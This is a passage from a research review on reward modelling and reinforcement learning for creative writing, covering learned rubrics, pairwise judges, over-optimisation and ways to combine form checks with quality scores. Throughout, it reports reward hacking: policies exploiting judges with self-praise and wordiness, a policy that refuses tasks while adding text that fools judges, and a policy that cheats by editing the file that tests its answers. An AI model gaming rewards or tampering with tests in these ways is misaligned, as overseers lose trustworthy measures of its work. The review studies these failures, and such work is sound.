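Choosing excellent human texts reduces this risk. For stories, the researchers relied on literary prizes to choose them. For papers, they had Muse Spark rate the writing in 400 papers and used the top 13 for rubric learning, so a model chose the examples that were meant to correct models' taste.

The other danger is that the rubric ends up measuring whether a human or a machine wrote a text. Any consistent difference between human and machine writing can be used to widen the gap between their scores, whether or not readers care about it. The instruction to ignore superficial tells may not prevent this, and the best meta-prompt specifically calls for rubrics that separate excellent human writing from "competent model completions".

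Li and colleagues offer some evidence against this. Under their learned rubrics, human papers outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points when the human writing was rated high in quality, 0.95 when it was rated medium and 0.37 when it was rated low. Rubrics that only detected human authorship would have produced similar gaps at all three levels. However, a model apparently assigned these quality ratings, so the result shows that two automatic measures agree, not that readers would agree with either.

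A less reassuring result comes from the second set of paper rubrics, which had to distinguish experts from the model after one round of training. When the researchers applied these rubrics to ten models, eight scored above the experts, including the untrained Qwen3.5-27B at 10.4 and GPT-5.6 at 11.5. The rubrics seem to detect one model's bad habits, which makes them useful for correcting that model but not as a general standard of good writing.

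The story model also changed in ways the rubric did not capture. Its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the novelists averaged 17. Its use of semicolons rose from 0.15 to 1.44 per 100 words, while the novelists used 0.91. The novels were old enough to be out of copyright, so long sentences and semicolons may have served as signs of the right author, and the model overshot. In a further run, the researchers multiplied the rubric score by a program's measure of how closely 12 such features matched the original passage. The average sentence fell to 20 words, and the rubric score was 8.2 with or without this correction.

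Comparing texts by the same kind of author avoids much of the problem. LitBench does this by pairing human stories with each other. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) first trained a reward model on human stories paired with machine-written ones. It quickly learned to tell them apart but was a poor judge, which they attribute partly to surface differences. So for some training pairs, they had language models write both continuations of a story, but provided the human author's continuation for only one of them. They assumed that the version written with it was better, and checked this on 20 pairs.

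Their full training set had about 100,000 pairs from several methods. They tested judges on picking the best of four stories, where guessing would score 25%. Their reward model was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o, the best existing judge they tried. Several standard reward models scored below 25%. The existing judges did much worse when the best story was by a human, as the Meta results would suggest. However, four language models first ranked the machine-written stories, and people then checked the results or settled strong disagreements, so some of the "correct" answers may reflect language models' preferences.

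### One judge per reader

A judge trained on everyone's choices averages their tastes. Suppose 70% of readers prefer poem A to poem B by 2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, while the other 30% prefer B by the same amount. A reader from the first group chooses A 88% of the time, and one from the second group 12% of the time. A therefore wins 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 ≈ 65% of comparisons, and a shared reward model learns a difference of about 0.63, the same as if every reader mildly preferred A.

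The alternative is to fit a judge to each reader. *SlopBench* (2026) reports that Garbacea and colleagues fitted separate Bradley–Terry models to the votes of 115 people in an online arena for comparing AI models. The individual rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking, whereas individual Elo ratings, which update after each vote, had a correlation of 0.43. Some of the apparent disagreement with the overall ranking is therefore probably an effect of the statistical method.

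Differences in what readers respond to are more stable. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) trained a small classifier for each reader to predict their preferences from measurable features of the text, then grouped readers whose classifiers relied on similar features. Most general readers fell into one group and most critics and experts into the other, although the grouping used no information about their backgrounds. Literature students were split between the two. If tastes cluster like this, a developer might need only a few judges, each trained on the pooled ratings of similar readers.

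In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to predict individual experts' answers on the Torrance writing test. They used five fairly subjective questions from the test's fourteen, which gave 720 yes-or-no verdicts on 48 stories. Their system first estimates a verdict from the story, the question and a number identifying the expert. It estimates the verdict again after reading the expert's written explanation, then passes the difference between the two estimates to a classifier that predicts the verdict.

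With a 7-billion-parameter model, the predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with the experts' verdicts. The correlation for GPT-5 was 0.24 when it was given one example from the same expert. Standard fine-tuning also did poorly, with a kappa of 0.17 compared with 0.43 for the new method.

These gains may not carry over to new work. The system uses only three identifying numbers, although ten experts took part in the original study, so one number may stand for several people. A bigger problem is that the score, as the paper defines it, depends on the expert's explanation, and an expert who writes that a story's form is conventional has practically given the verdict. During training, a judge would have to score poems that the expert has never read, so it would have no explanation to use.

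## What happens when a model is trained against an automatic judge?

Suppose a judge overrates poems that end with a moral. If few of the poems used to test the judge end that way, the flaw will hardly lower its test accuracy, but a policy trained on its scores will end more and more of its poems with a moral. Past some point, the judge's score keeps rising while independent assessments level off or fall, which researchers call over-optimisation.

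### A score that keeps rising

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people about every stage of training would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

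They tried two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the small model scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the gain shrinks. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak comes at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The gain reaches zero at d = 4, which corresponds to the best of about 24 million, and few developers would sample that many. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update starts from the previous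 one and the distance keeps growing.

Random error in the judge can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Stories that score 2 points above average are then, on average, 1 point better than the average story, so quality still rises with the score, but half as fast. For quality to drop, the errors must follow some other pattern, such as growing larger as the writing becomes less like the judge's training examples.

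A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the large model's score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and may do harm. A developer with 4,000 labelled pairs (log M ≈ 8.3) would need 16 million to double the useful K, and this would increase the achievable gain by a factor of only √2, or about 41%. The formula omits constants, and the study used a 70-billion-parameter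 model in place of human readers, so these numbers are only a guide to how slowly the returns grow.

### Which flaw comes first

A judge can have many flaws that training never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that decide whether answers to mathematics problems are correct. Some accept worthless answers, such as a single bracket. A policy can only be rewarded for a trick it actually tries, so the researchers calculated each trick's "exposure":

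exposure = rollouts per step × how often the policy uses the trick × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge wrongly rewards 90% of poems that praise themselves and 60% of poems that end with a moral. If the policy writes self-praise in 1% of its poems and morals in 4%, then 256 rollouts produce about 2.3 rewarded poems with self-praise and 6.1 with morals. Morals should therefore become common first, even though the judge wrongly rewards self-praise at a higher rate.

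The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge. The trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. When a rule blocked one trick, another could take its place, and exposure correctly predicted the replacement in three of four such runs.

One judge was 97.9% accurate on existing answers and another was 93.3% accurate, but on hard problems policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one. Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the policy to use the tricks, because the original model used them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Writing habits such as clichés and tidy morals are far more common than that in ordinary model output, so a policy may exploit a writing judge without this fine-tuning.

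### Judge errors and missing criteria

Rubrics split a judgment into smaller questions, which can make the reward more reliable. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubric scores in medicine and science. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the best version of their method did up to 31% better than training on a judge's direct rating.

A rubric-based reward can fail because the judge applies the criteria wrongly or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which covered medicine and science, not creative writing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the answers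 against the same rubrics.

To measure judge error, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Incorrect new credits, medicine | Incorrect new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

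With the weak judge, most of what the model appeared to learn late in training was wrong by the panel's standard. The judge's most common error was to accept a two-part criterion when only half of it was met. For example, if a story rubric asked for a storm that forces a lighthouse keeper to seek help, the judge might give credit for the storm alone.

The strong judge made fewer mistakes, but the answers still got worse overall. In medicine, panel members preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

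This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% to criteria about accuracy or about what to leave out. The easiest way to score well was to add more. The unaided rubrics for academic papers had the same fault. A story rubric that rewards sensory detail, subtext and a surprising turn could similarly lead a model to cram all three into a story.

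The strong judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. These figures also come from models, and the researchers ran each setting only once. But reward models often favour longer answers, so the preference for the shorter originals is unlikely to be just a bias in the judges.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns to satisfy the rubric, the two probabilities move closer together. With the weak judge, they stopped converging at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising. This test can show that a model has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric is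 incomplete.

### Comparing a story with its neighbour

Conventional reward models score each text on its own. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a judge that compares two texts. The judge writes principles for the task, criticises both texts and then scores each from 0 to 10. Training uses only the order of the two scores.

The method compares each rollout with a reference text picked at random from the current group of rollouts, because a fixed reference would soon become too easy to beat. A rollout earns +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't, and this reward serves directly as its advantage. If the reference is unusually good or bad, nearly every rollout gets the same reward, so the method discards a prompt when at least 13 of its 16 rollouts do.

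The researchers trained Qwen3-32B-Base this way, and trained another copy using GRPO with a conventional reward model.

| Model | WritingBench, a public test | The researchers' own test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Trained on single scores | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Trained on comparisons | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The model with the best WritingBench score sometimes wrote unreadable gibberish. Its texts were about 45% longer than those of the model trained on comparisons, and its added explanations of why its own work was good were seven times as long. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists self-praise and wordiness among the usual ways models exploit rubric judges.

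The comparison judge was less accurate than the conventional reward model on existing texts. On one set of creative writing, it agreed with people 57.5% of the time, against 64.7% for the reward model. As with the mathematics judges, the less accurate judge was harder to exploit. But the training algorithms also differed, which may partly explain the result.

The scores on the researchers' own test came from another reward model, which they say agrees well with people. Their human evaluation gives weaker support. It compared two models that started from a version already fine-tuned for writing. People preferred the one trained on comparisons 28 times and the one trained on single scores 18 times, with 120 ties, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

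### A judge trained on screenwriters' choices

*Rewarding Creativity*, by Li and colleagues, applied the same idea to stories, using the screenwriters' labels described earlier. In each task, the model is given the characters, the plot so far and an outline, and writes the next part.

The labels recorded only which story was better, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each pair and choose a winner. They kept an analysis only if Gemini chose the same story as the screenwriter regardless of which story came first. About 1,400 of more than 4,000 pairs passed this test. The researchers trained the judge to imitate those analyses, then used reinforcement learning to train it on the rest of the pairs and on additional pairs where several leading models had agreed.

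On 500 new pairs, the judge matched the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a conventional reward model of the same size. The researchers then used the judge to train a 72-billion-parameter story model, with a random rollout as the comparison text, as in *Writing-Zero*. People compared its stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

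| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Same model trained with the conventional reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

This is better evidence than *Writing-Zero*'s, because people preferred the result by a wide margin. Part of the second result came from changing the training algorithm to give more weight to confident mistakes and hesitant successes. When both models had that change, the one trained with the new judge still won 62.7% of comparisons.

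The conventional reward model performed close to chance, though, so almost any competent judge should have beaten it. The experiment shows that training with a better judge can produce a model that writes better stories. But because people saw only the finished model's stories, it doesn't show whether further training would have begun to undo the gain.

### A new criterion every hundred steps

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried to keep training useful for longer by changing the judge's criteria. They needed no human labels or stronger model because they relied on a model's ability to recognise a better story than it usually writes. When Qwen3-4B picked the best of several of its own stories, GPT-5.2 preferred that story to a single attempt more than half the time, and did so more often when there were more stories to pick from.

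Training works as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of stories for one prompt, eight in the experiments.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of stories on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. A story's score is the share of the other stories that it beats.
3. After 100 steps, the researchers add a second criterion, and they add another every 100 steps after that.
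4. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.
5. Each story's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

Take a group of four haiku at a stage with three criteria. Coherence and imagery came earlier, so each has a weight of 1/4, and the ending is new, so it has a weight of 1/2. Suppose haiku A beats two of the other three on coherence, all three on imagery and one on its ending. Its reward is

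1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 3/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.583

The other three could work out like this:

| Haiku | Coherence wins | Imagery wins | Ending wins | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.583 | +0.083 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.417 | −0.083 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.500 | 0 |

A and B did equally well on the two older criteria, and A comes out ahead only because its ending beat one other ending. D has the best ending but gains nothing because it lost every other comparison.

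The average reward is always 0.5 because every comparison has one winner and one loser. It therefore can't reach a ceiling the way an absolute score does when the judge gives every story full marks. Like a panel's relative ratings, it also can't show whether the stories are improving.

The researchers chose 100 training steps after training models on one criterion at a time for 200 steps. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined because of over-optimisation.

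With the full method, performance on FictionBench, a set of story prompts judged by GPT-5.2, kept improving past 1,000 steps. By about step 1,300, the trained model was winning roughly 75% of comparisons with the starting model. A model trained on scores from a fixed rubric levelled off early, at between 55% and 65%. To see what each part contributed, the researchers also tested them separately:

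| FictionBench win rate over the starting model | All criteria from the start | New criterion every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores each story alone | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Judge compares pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain on stories came from comparing pairs. Adding criteria gradually did nothing by itself but contributed about four points when combined with pairwise comparison. On HealthBench, however, the gradual rubric with ordinary scores improved results by 13.4%, close to the full method's 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can reliably score medical criteria one answer at a time because questions such as whether an answer lists the side effects are fairly factual. The quality of a plot is easier to judge by comparison.

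Adding a KL penalty brought the win rate on stories down to 50.5%, no better than the starting model. A strong penalty also kept Yoon and colleagues' small model from learning much.

Three professional annotators also compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. Independent votes at that rate would have produced agreement on only about 38%, so the improvement was probably clear in many pairs. But the annotators compared the trained model only with the starting model, so the evidence that gradual criteria beat a fixed rubric comes entirely from automatic judges, whose results weren't always consistent. On another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model in 59.2% of direct comparisons with the starting model, but gave the two almost the same rubric scores, 40.0 for the trained model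 and 40.8 for the starting model.

The method also requires many comparisons. Eight stories make 28 pairs, and judging each pair on the 13 criteria used in these experiments takes 364 comparisons per prompt. Picking one of the eight at random and comparing the others with it, as *Writing-Zero* does, takes seven.

### Prevention or delay?

Comparing pairs removes the ceiling but leaves the judge's biases in place. Suppose two haiku are equally good, but one comes with a line praising it. A judge with a slight bias towards self-praise might give both the same score out of ten, but if it has to choose between them, the bias decides the winner. Training can then push the whole group towards more and more self-praise.

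In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used the small judges to train policies. When the small judges gave a score immediately, every policy ended up scoring well with the small judge and poorly with the large one. Using larger judges for training delayed the decline in the large judge's scores but did not prevent it, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the large judge stopped it.

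Judges that reasoned before scoring did not solve the problem, although the large judge's scores kept rising too. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the best-scoring policy was refusing to do the tasks and adding text that led judges to rate the refusal as correct. This fooled the small judge, the large judge and GPT-4.1, which judged the creative writing section of a public benchmark called Arena-Hard and gave this 8-billion-parameter model 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5.

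Comparing pairs of outputs does not prevent a policy from exploiting the judge. The team repeated the experiment with judges that compared pairs, and rewarded each output by the share of its group that it beat, as Motwani and colleagues do for a single criterion. The large judge's ratings of the policy trained with a non-reasoning judge fell again. The policy trained with a reasoning judge scored 90.8% on the creative writing section, again with outputs that misled the judge.

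Changing the criteria should help against tricks that work on only one of them. A model that has learned to raise its imagery score by piling up adjectives gains less from doing so once imagery counts for only a small part of the reward. But self-praise or a false claim of success could raise the score on every criterion, so adding a new criterion wouldn't stop either. Nobody has yet tested a gradual rubric against such a trick.

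A long run without visible exploitation is also weak evidence of safety. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed reward checks, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, the large judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before they shot up. Motwani and colleagues trained for about 1,300 steps. Their annotators would surely have noticed if the model had refused to write stories, so nothing that drastic had happened by the end. But steps in different experiments aren't equivalent, and their run could still have gone wrong with more training.

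On current evidence, pairwise rewards and changing criteria delay exploitation of the judge, which is useful if the model improves in the meantime. To use this delay safely, a developer could have judges that were not used in training compare versions of the model saved every 200 steps, say, and keep the last version they preferred to the one before it.

Careful readers can miss a fault that shows only across many texts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors, which spread through several of the company's released models. One reward encouraged a playful "Nerdy" personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers higher if they mentioned one of these creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also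 grew in answers written without that personality, although the reward never applied to them.

OpenAI points out that a single goblin in an answer could be charming, so a reader comparing two answers might well choose the one with the goblin. The problem shows up only when someone counts goblins across thousands of answers. OpenAI eventually removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and also learned to overuse them.

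## How can a form check be combined with a signal for quality?

A syllable counter passes nonsense that has the right number of syllables, and an automatic judge may give its highest score to a haiku with one syllable too many. A developer who uses both has to combine their scores into one reward. The formula matters because GRPO reinforces poems that score above their group's average, and the same poem can be above average under one formula and below it under another.

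### Four poems

Suppose the policy writes four haiku about the heron, and a judge scores each for quality from 0 to 10. Poems A and B pass the form check, with quality scores of 2 and 8. Poems C and D fail it, with scores of 9 and 4. Here are four ways to compute the reward.

- **Form only:** 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
- **Sum:** the form reward plus a tenth of the quality score.
- **Product:** the form reward times a tenth of the quality score.
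- **Threshold:** 0 for a failure. A passing poem gets 1, plus another 1 if its quality is above a threshold, or minus 0.5 if it isn't. Pyatkin and colleagues proposed this rule. Here the threshold is 5.

The table gives each poem's reward, followed in brackets by its distance from the group's mean.

| Rule | A (passes, 2) | B (passes, 8) | C (fails, 9) | D (fails, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 1 (+0.5) | 1 (+0.5) | 0 (−0.5) | 0 (−0.5) |
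| Sum | 1.2 (+0.125) | 1.8 (+0.725) | 0.9 (−0.175) | 0.4 (−0.675) |
| Product | 0.2 (−0.05) | 0.8 (+0.55) | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.25) |
| Threshold | 0.5 (−0.125) | 2 (+1.375) | 0 (−0.625) | 0 (−0.625) |

Checking form alone gives poems A and B the same reward. Adding a quality score to the form score gives B the higher reward but still reinforces A. Multiplying the two scores or using the threshold rule puts A's reward below the mean, so training makes poems like A rarer.

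The sum could also discourage A if form counted for less, but then it might reinforce C. If a pass is worth w points instead of 1, the group's mean is 0.5w + 0.575. A is below the mean when w is less than 0.75, and C is below it when w is more than 0.65, so only a weight between 0.65 and 0.75 discourages both. The range differs for other groups of poems, and some groups have no such range, so no single weight works throughout training.

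### What multiplying does

When the form reward is 0 or 1, multiplying it by the quality score is equivalent to counting quality only for works that pass. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proves this equivalence for the related problem of discouraging long answers, and points out that multiplication becomes a softer gate when both scores are graded.

A softer gate gives partial credit to poems that fail the form check. Suppose each correct line of a haiku earns a third of a point, and C has two correct lines and D one. The products are 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.13 for D, with a mean of 0.43. C is now above the mean, so training reinforces a poem with the wrong syllable count. That may be worth accepting early on, when few poems pass, because with a strict gate the policy learns nothing from a group in which every poem fails.

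*CreativeGame* (2026) describes a game-generating system with a different kind of soft gate. The reward is a weighted sum of seven terms, including how new the game's mechanics are. The system halves the total if the game fails a test run and quarters it if a playability score is too low. A game that scores 0.8 but doesn't run still gets 0.4, more than a working game that scores 0.3.

Even a strict product can strongly reinforce a poor poem. If A were the only passing poem in its group, the rewards would be 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so A's advantage would be +1.73, the same as a perfect poem would get in its place. The threshold rule has the same problem. Both rules discourage a poor passing poem only when the group also contains a better one, which is least likely at the start of training, when passes are rare. A developer could avoid this by first fine-tuning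 the model until it passes fairly often, or by giving poor passing poems a lower reward than failing ones.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) give the best direct comparison between multiplying the form and quality scores and adding them. Alongside the policy, they trained a second model, called a discriminator, to tell the policy's outputs from a set of examples, usually written by people. The policy's reward was the verifier's score multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that the output was one of the examples.

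In one test, the policy had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. Suppose the discriminator gives an edited file a probability of 0.02 and an honest but wrong answer 0.5. Adding this probability to the test's reward gives 1.02 for cheating and 0.5 for the wrong answer. Multiplying the two gives 0.02 for cheating and about 0.5 for a correct honest answer. With the product, the policy cheated about 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The sum still rewarded cheating and did much worse. On a second task, fixing code bugs, the sum and the product performed about equally well because the two signals rarely conflicted.

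Damani and colleagues also used the product for stories, but without a form check. One factor was an automatic judge's decision on whether each story beat a human one, and the other came from the discriminator. According to a different judge, the share of stories that beat human ones rose from 2% to 22%. The discriminator worked badly on whole stories because it relied on their length, and the policy's stories kept alternating between long and short. It worked better on short descriptions of plot, style and tone. Like a rubric learned from expert writing, a discriminator can end up measuring who wrote a text instead of how good it is.

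### The threshold rule in training

Pyatkin and colleagues devised their threshold rule after seeing the effects of form-only training on Tülu 3. They used a general reward model as the quality signal and set the threshold at 7, roughly that model's average score.

| Test | Before training | Form only | With the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general answers) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
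| IFEval (constraints used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (new constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30.0 |

The threshold rule prevented most of the damage to general answers, but it also eliminated about three quarters of the gain on new constraints. Some of that loss may come from differences in training. The run with the rule lasted 1,100 steps, while the researchers' runs typically took about 2,000, and it used 8 rollouts per prompt instead of 16.

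The formula may also be partly responsible. It adds the bonus to any answer with a form reward above zero, and when a prompt has several constraints, meeting just one is enough. If each constraint is worth a point, a well-written answer that meets one of three scores 2, nearly as much as the 2.5 for a poor answer that meets all three. Adding the bonus only to answers that meet every constraint would fix this, but fewer rollouts would qualify.

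### A penalty that adapts to the group

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the technology company Tencent, starts with quality scores and subtracts a penalty from the score of every work that breaks a constraint. The penalty is just large enough to put the highest-scoring of these works a fixed distance below the group's mean after the penalty, so all of them get a negative advantage.

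For n works, of which k break a constraint, the smallest such penalty is

δ = (n × v + n × γ − S) / (n − k)

Here v is the highest quality score among the works that break a constraint, γ is the required distance below the mean, and S is the sum of all the quality scores. For the four haiku, with γ = 1, the penalty is (4 × 9 + 4 × 1 − 23) / 2 = 8.5. Subtracting it from C and D gives these results:

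| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 2 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| After the penalty | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Distance from the new mean of 1.5 | +0.5 | +6.5 | −1 | −6 |

C ends up exactly 1 below the mean, as intended. But the penalties also lower the mean, which leaves A above it despite its quality score of 2. After division by the standard deviation, A's advantage is +0.11, compared with +1.46 for B, so training reinforces A slightly. The method guarantees that training discourages broken constraints, but training can still reinforce a bad poem. If no work in the group passes, the formula would divide by zero, so the method discards the group.

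The researchers trained their quality model on 200,000 human choices between pairs of texts. To check constraints, they used the language model Qwen2.5-72B to write a checklist for each request. A text passed only if Qwen2.5-72B marked every item as met. They compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-32B. In this table, WritingBench is a writing score from a judge model, and WriteEval is how often a judge chose the model's text over the best of six leading models' answers. The last two columns measure how well the model follows instructions.

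| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Average of both | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

Rewarding constraints alone made the writing worse, in line with the instruction-following experiments, and rewarding quality alone made the model worse at following constraints. RLMR improved both writing quality and constraint following, and it beat the simple average in 15 of 16 comparisons across four models and these four tests. However, the average weighted both scores equally, and a better weighting might have narrowed the gap. RLMR also skipped groups whose scores were all very high or all very low. Without this filtering, its WritingBench score was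 7.34, only slightly above the simple average's 7.13.

The human results are harder to interpret because Liao and colleagues report two sets of figures without explaining how they relate. In the abstract, they report that RLMR won 72.75% of comparisons judged by experts. In the body, they describe a test on 200 prompts in which RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons with the quality-only model and 33.5% with the simple average, with ties counted separately. The smaller figures suggest that readers often saw little difference between RLMR and the simple average.

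### Constraints first, or quality first?

A developer can also train on form and quality in separate stages, which avoids combining the scores. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, did this with a model called Rubicon because training on both kinds of task together often made the model worse overall. In what they called a "seesaw effect", training only on creativity and empathy lowered its IFEval score by 5.9 points, while training only on instructions lowered its score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points.

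Huang and colleagues therefore trained Rubicon on constraints first, using programs and fixed rubrics, and then on creative and other open-ended work, using rubrics written for individual prompts. Its score on a creative writing benchmark rose from 77.8 to 81.9. Its IFEval score fell from 83.6 to 81.7, a much smaller drop than creative training alone had caused, and its scores on two other tests of instruction following improved. They describe the schedule as a practical fix and don't claim it is the best one. They didn't report results for the opposite order.

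They also gave an answer zero reward, whatever its other merits, if it opened with praise for the user's question or later included praise for itself. This blocks the self-praise that other judges have rewarded, at least when the check can recognise it.

NVIDIA has tried training for quality before form, and the reverse. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started with a reward model trained on human preferences. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of general answers, from 71.7 to 89.9, but cut its score on IFEval, a test of checkable constraints, from 66.3 to 45.5. When the developers then trained on constraints with a reward that checked only form, the model lost some of its gain in general answers, so they used the reward model in that stage too.

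*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) began by training on constraints without a reward model. It reports that later preference training repaired the resulting damage to general answers and had a negligible effect on instruction following. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also describes training on checkable rewards first and human preferences last.

Surprisingly, preference training lowered the first model's IFEval score by 20.8 points but hardly affected its successor's. The judge may explain the difference. The first model's reward model only output a score, and its developers suspected that a stronger one that writes out its reasoning would follow strict constraints better. The second model used a judge that generates text. The two projects also differed in other ways, so this is only a guess.

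Another argument for training a haiku generator on quality last is that a program can filter out poems with the wrong syllable count but not dull ones. If the final stage makes the model a little worse at counting syllables, the program can reject the poems that fail and ask for new ones.

### A band of acceptable likelihood

All these methods need a quality model, which uses computing power and which the policy may learn to exploit. Yoon and colleagues tried to do without one. The reference model can calculate the probability of the response given the request alone, which is the factor that a form-only reward omits. That model is usually already in memory for the KL penalty.

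Adding a bonus that rises with the average probability of the words made answers longer, more repetitive and much worse. Qwen3-1.7B's average answer grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model gives it a high probability of appearing again, so each repetition raises the average. Suppose the first 20 tokens of an answer have an average log-probability of −2, and the model then adds 80 repeated tokens that average −0.1. The overall average rises to −0.48, which is equivalent to a rise in probability from about 14% per token to 62%.

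Their method, CALIF, only requires the likelihood to fall within a band.

1. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraint and once without it.
2. The reference model calculates the average log-probability per token of both answers, given only the request. The answer written under the constraint sets the lower limit, and the free answer sets the upper limit.
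3. During training, the reference model scores each rollout in the same way.
4. A rollout inside the band gets its form reward plus 0.1, provided it met at least one constraint. A rollout below the band gets only its form reward. A rollout above the band gets zero.

The words in the earlier heron haiku had an average probability of one in ten, and those in the nonsense haiku had one of one in ten thousand. If each word is one token, the average log-probabilities are −2.3 and −9.2. With a band from −2.8 to −1.9, the heron poem earns 1.1 and the nonsense poem earns 1. A haiku that just repeats "the heron" might average −0.5 and would earn nothing, even with the right number of syllables.

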